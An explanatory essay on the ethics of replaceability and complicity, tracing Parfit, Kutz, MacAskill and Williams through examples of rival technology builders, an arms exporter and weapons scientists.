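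If two men shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If only the difference each man made mattered, neither would have done anything wrong. Derek Parfit used this case in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Petersson (2004) notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about cases like this one.

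Suppose two builders each justify building a technology by saying that the other will build it anyway. The technology will destroy a city if either builds it, and both do, so neither could have saved the city by stopping alone. By Parfit's 1984 argument, both acted wrongly, and neither can use the other as an excuse.

Parfit changed his mind four years later, writing in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) that "the mistake was mine". If the other builder will go ahead whatever I do, my abstaining saves nobody, so the effects of my act do not make it wrong. He suggested that consequentialists could still say the two builders *together* act wrongly, because together they could have done better. Each builder would then have acted rightly even though the pair had not, just as people who are weak individually can be strong together. But this is a judgement about the ideal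 outcome, and Parfit thought it did not tell either builder what to do. Each has to choose the act with the best expected results, given the evidence about what the other will do.

This is less lenient than it sounds. In the city example, abstaining can't make things worse, and it saves the city if the other builder also abstains. If there is a 5% chance of that, abstaining gives the city a 5% chance of survival, while building gives it none. A builder with no other reason to go ahead can therefore use the excuse only if the rival is certain to build. Likewise, if there is a 10% chance that the exporter's competitor would also refuse, and no third supplier exists, the exporter's refusal gives a 10% chance that the government won't get its rifles.

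Builders usually answer that abstaining alone would be worse than both sides building. If both sides would still like joint restraint best, they are in an assurance game. Parfit discussed such a game, taken from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which the outcome is equally bad whichever side abstains alone. He thought that even if each side considered the other equally likely to build or abstain, both should aim for the best outcome, because a 50% chance of the best outcome is worth more than the same chance of the second best.

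Parfit admitted that a credible joker could ruin this by telling each side that the other would not cooperate. But he also held that beliefs can justify an act only if they are reasonable. So an exporter who never checked whether the competitor would make the sale could not use that possibility as an excuse.

### Complicity without a causal difference

Christopher Kutz thinks people can be responsible for a harm even when they made no difference to it. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, he was responding to a problem with what most people assume, which is that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. Under that assumption, a group can do something terrible without any member being accountable, because none of them individually made a difference or had control.

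In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz replaced these assumptions with his Complicity Principle, which holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018). If the two gunmen planned the killing together, each is accountable for the death. If George took the job, he would be accountable for his part in the weapons programme, however slowly he worked.

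The exporter is a harder case because it intends to sell rifles, not to shoot protesters. Kutz discusses such cases separately as facilitation, which means helping with another person's wrong without intending to promote it. An exporter that also trained the police to fire on crowds would be much closer to a full participant.

Rival builders do not share a project either, since each wants the other to fail. Kutz's principle therefore fits the scientists within one programme better than it fits two competing programmes. Those scientists can't escape accountability by saying that someone else would have taken their place.

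A person can be accountable for a harm without having acted wrongly overall. A scientist might accept that he shares responsibility for a weapon and still believe that joining the programme prevented something worse. He would owe the weapon's victims an explanation, and "it would have happened without me" would not be enough.

### Replaceability as a reason to take the job

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) applies the same reasoning to good deeds. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. MacAskill argues that many people would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the money, because their replacement in that job would probably donate little.

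MacAskill extended this to some jobs that cause harm, including jobs in the arms industry. If a replacement would do the same harm to the same people, taking the job makes nobody worse off, and the donations make others better off. If taking the job changes who suffers, he thought the harm must be an unintended side effect that the benefits outweigh, unless the worker also reduces the total harm.

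His main historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. An exporter that sold the 10,000 rifles and spent the profit on saving lives could appeal to this argument. One that kept the profit could say it had made nobody worse off, but it would have no altruistic reason for the sale.

MacAskill granted for the sake of argument that Williams was right about George, but noted that many people have no deep commitment against the careers open to them. He also excluded jobs such as contract killer and concentration camp guard, but because these workers are replaceable too, he did so on other grounds, including stronger moral objections to the work itself and the likelihood that a decent person could not bear to do it.

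It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that replacing one person starts a chain, because the replacement leaves another position empty. Similarly, if the competitor's factory is already busy, taking the government's order may mean turning away another customer, who then goes to a third manufacturer. At the end of the chain somebody may get fewer rifles, even though the government gets all of its 10,000. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, advised readers to question people who use the argument to show that they will have little impact. It added that people well suited to a job are probably harder to replace.

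A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog warns that people may feel fully responsible for the good their donations do but only partly responsible for harm they cause together with others. It quotes a self-described Wall Street veteran who thought that everyone involved in mortgage securitisation would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage. MacAskill's method measures the difference one trader made, whereas the veteran counted the harm they all did together. Both could be right, for the same reason that Parfit's two builders could each act rightly while acting wrongly as a pair.

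### What each view asks of a builder

A utilitarian would tell a builder who believes the premises to go ahead only as long as doing so reduces the total harm. Glover would agree, but would have the builder also count the effect on other people's restraint and the good that the same skills could do elsewhere. Parfit, in his later view, would ask how strong the evidence is that the rival will build, and whether both sides could still reach the better outcome.

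Williams would not decide by the calculation alone. A scientist who has built her life around opposing such weapons could refuse even if someone worse would replace her, though her case for refusing would weaken as the harm she could prevent became larger and more immediate.

Under Kutz's principle, participants would still be accountable for what the programme does, even if they were right to join. MacAskill's argument applies only if they do something with their position that a replacement would not have done, such as making the technology safer or giving away what they earn.
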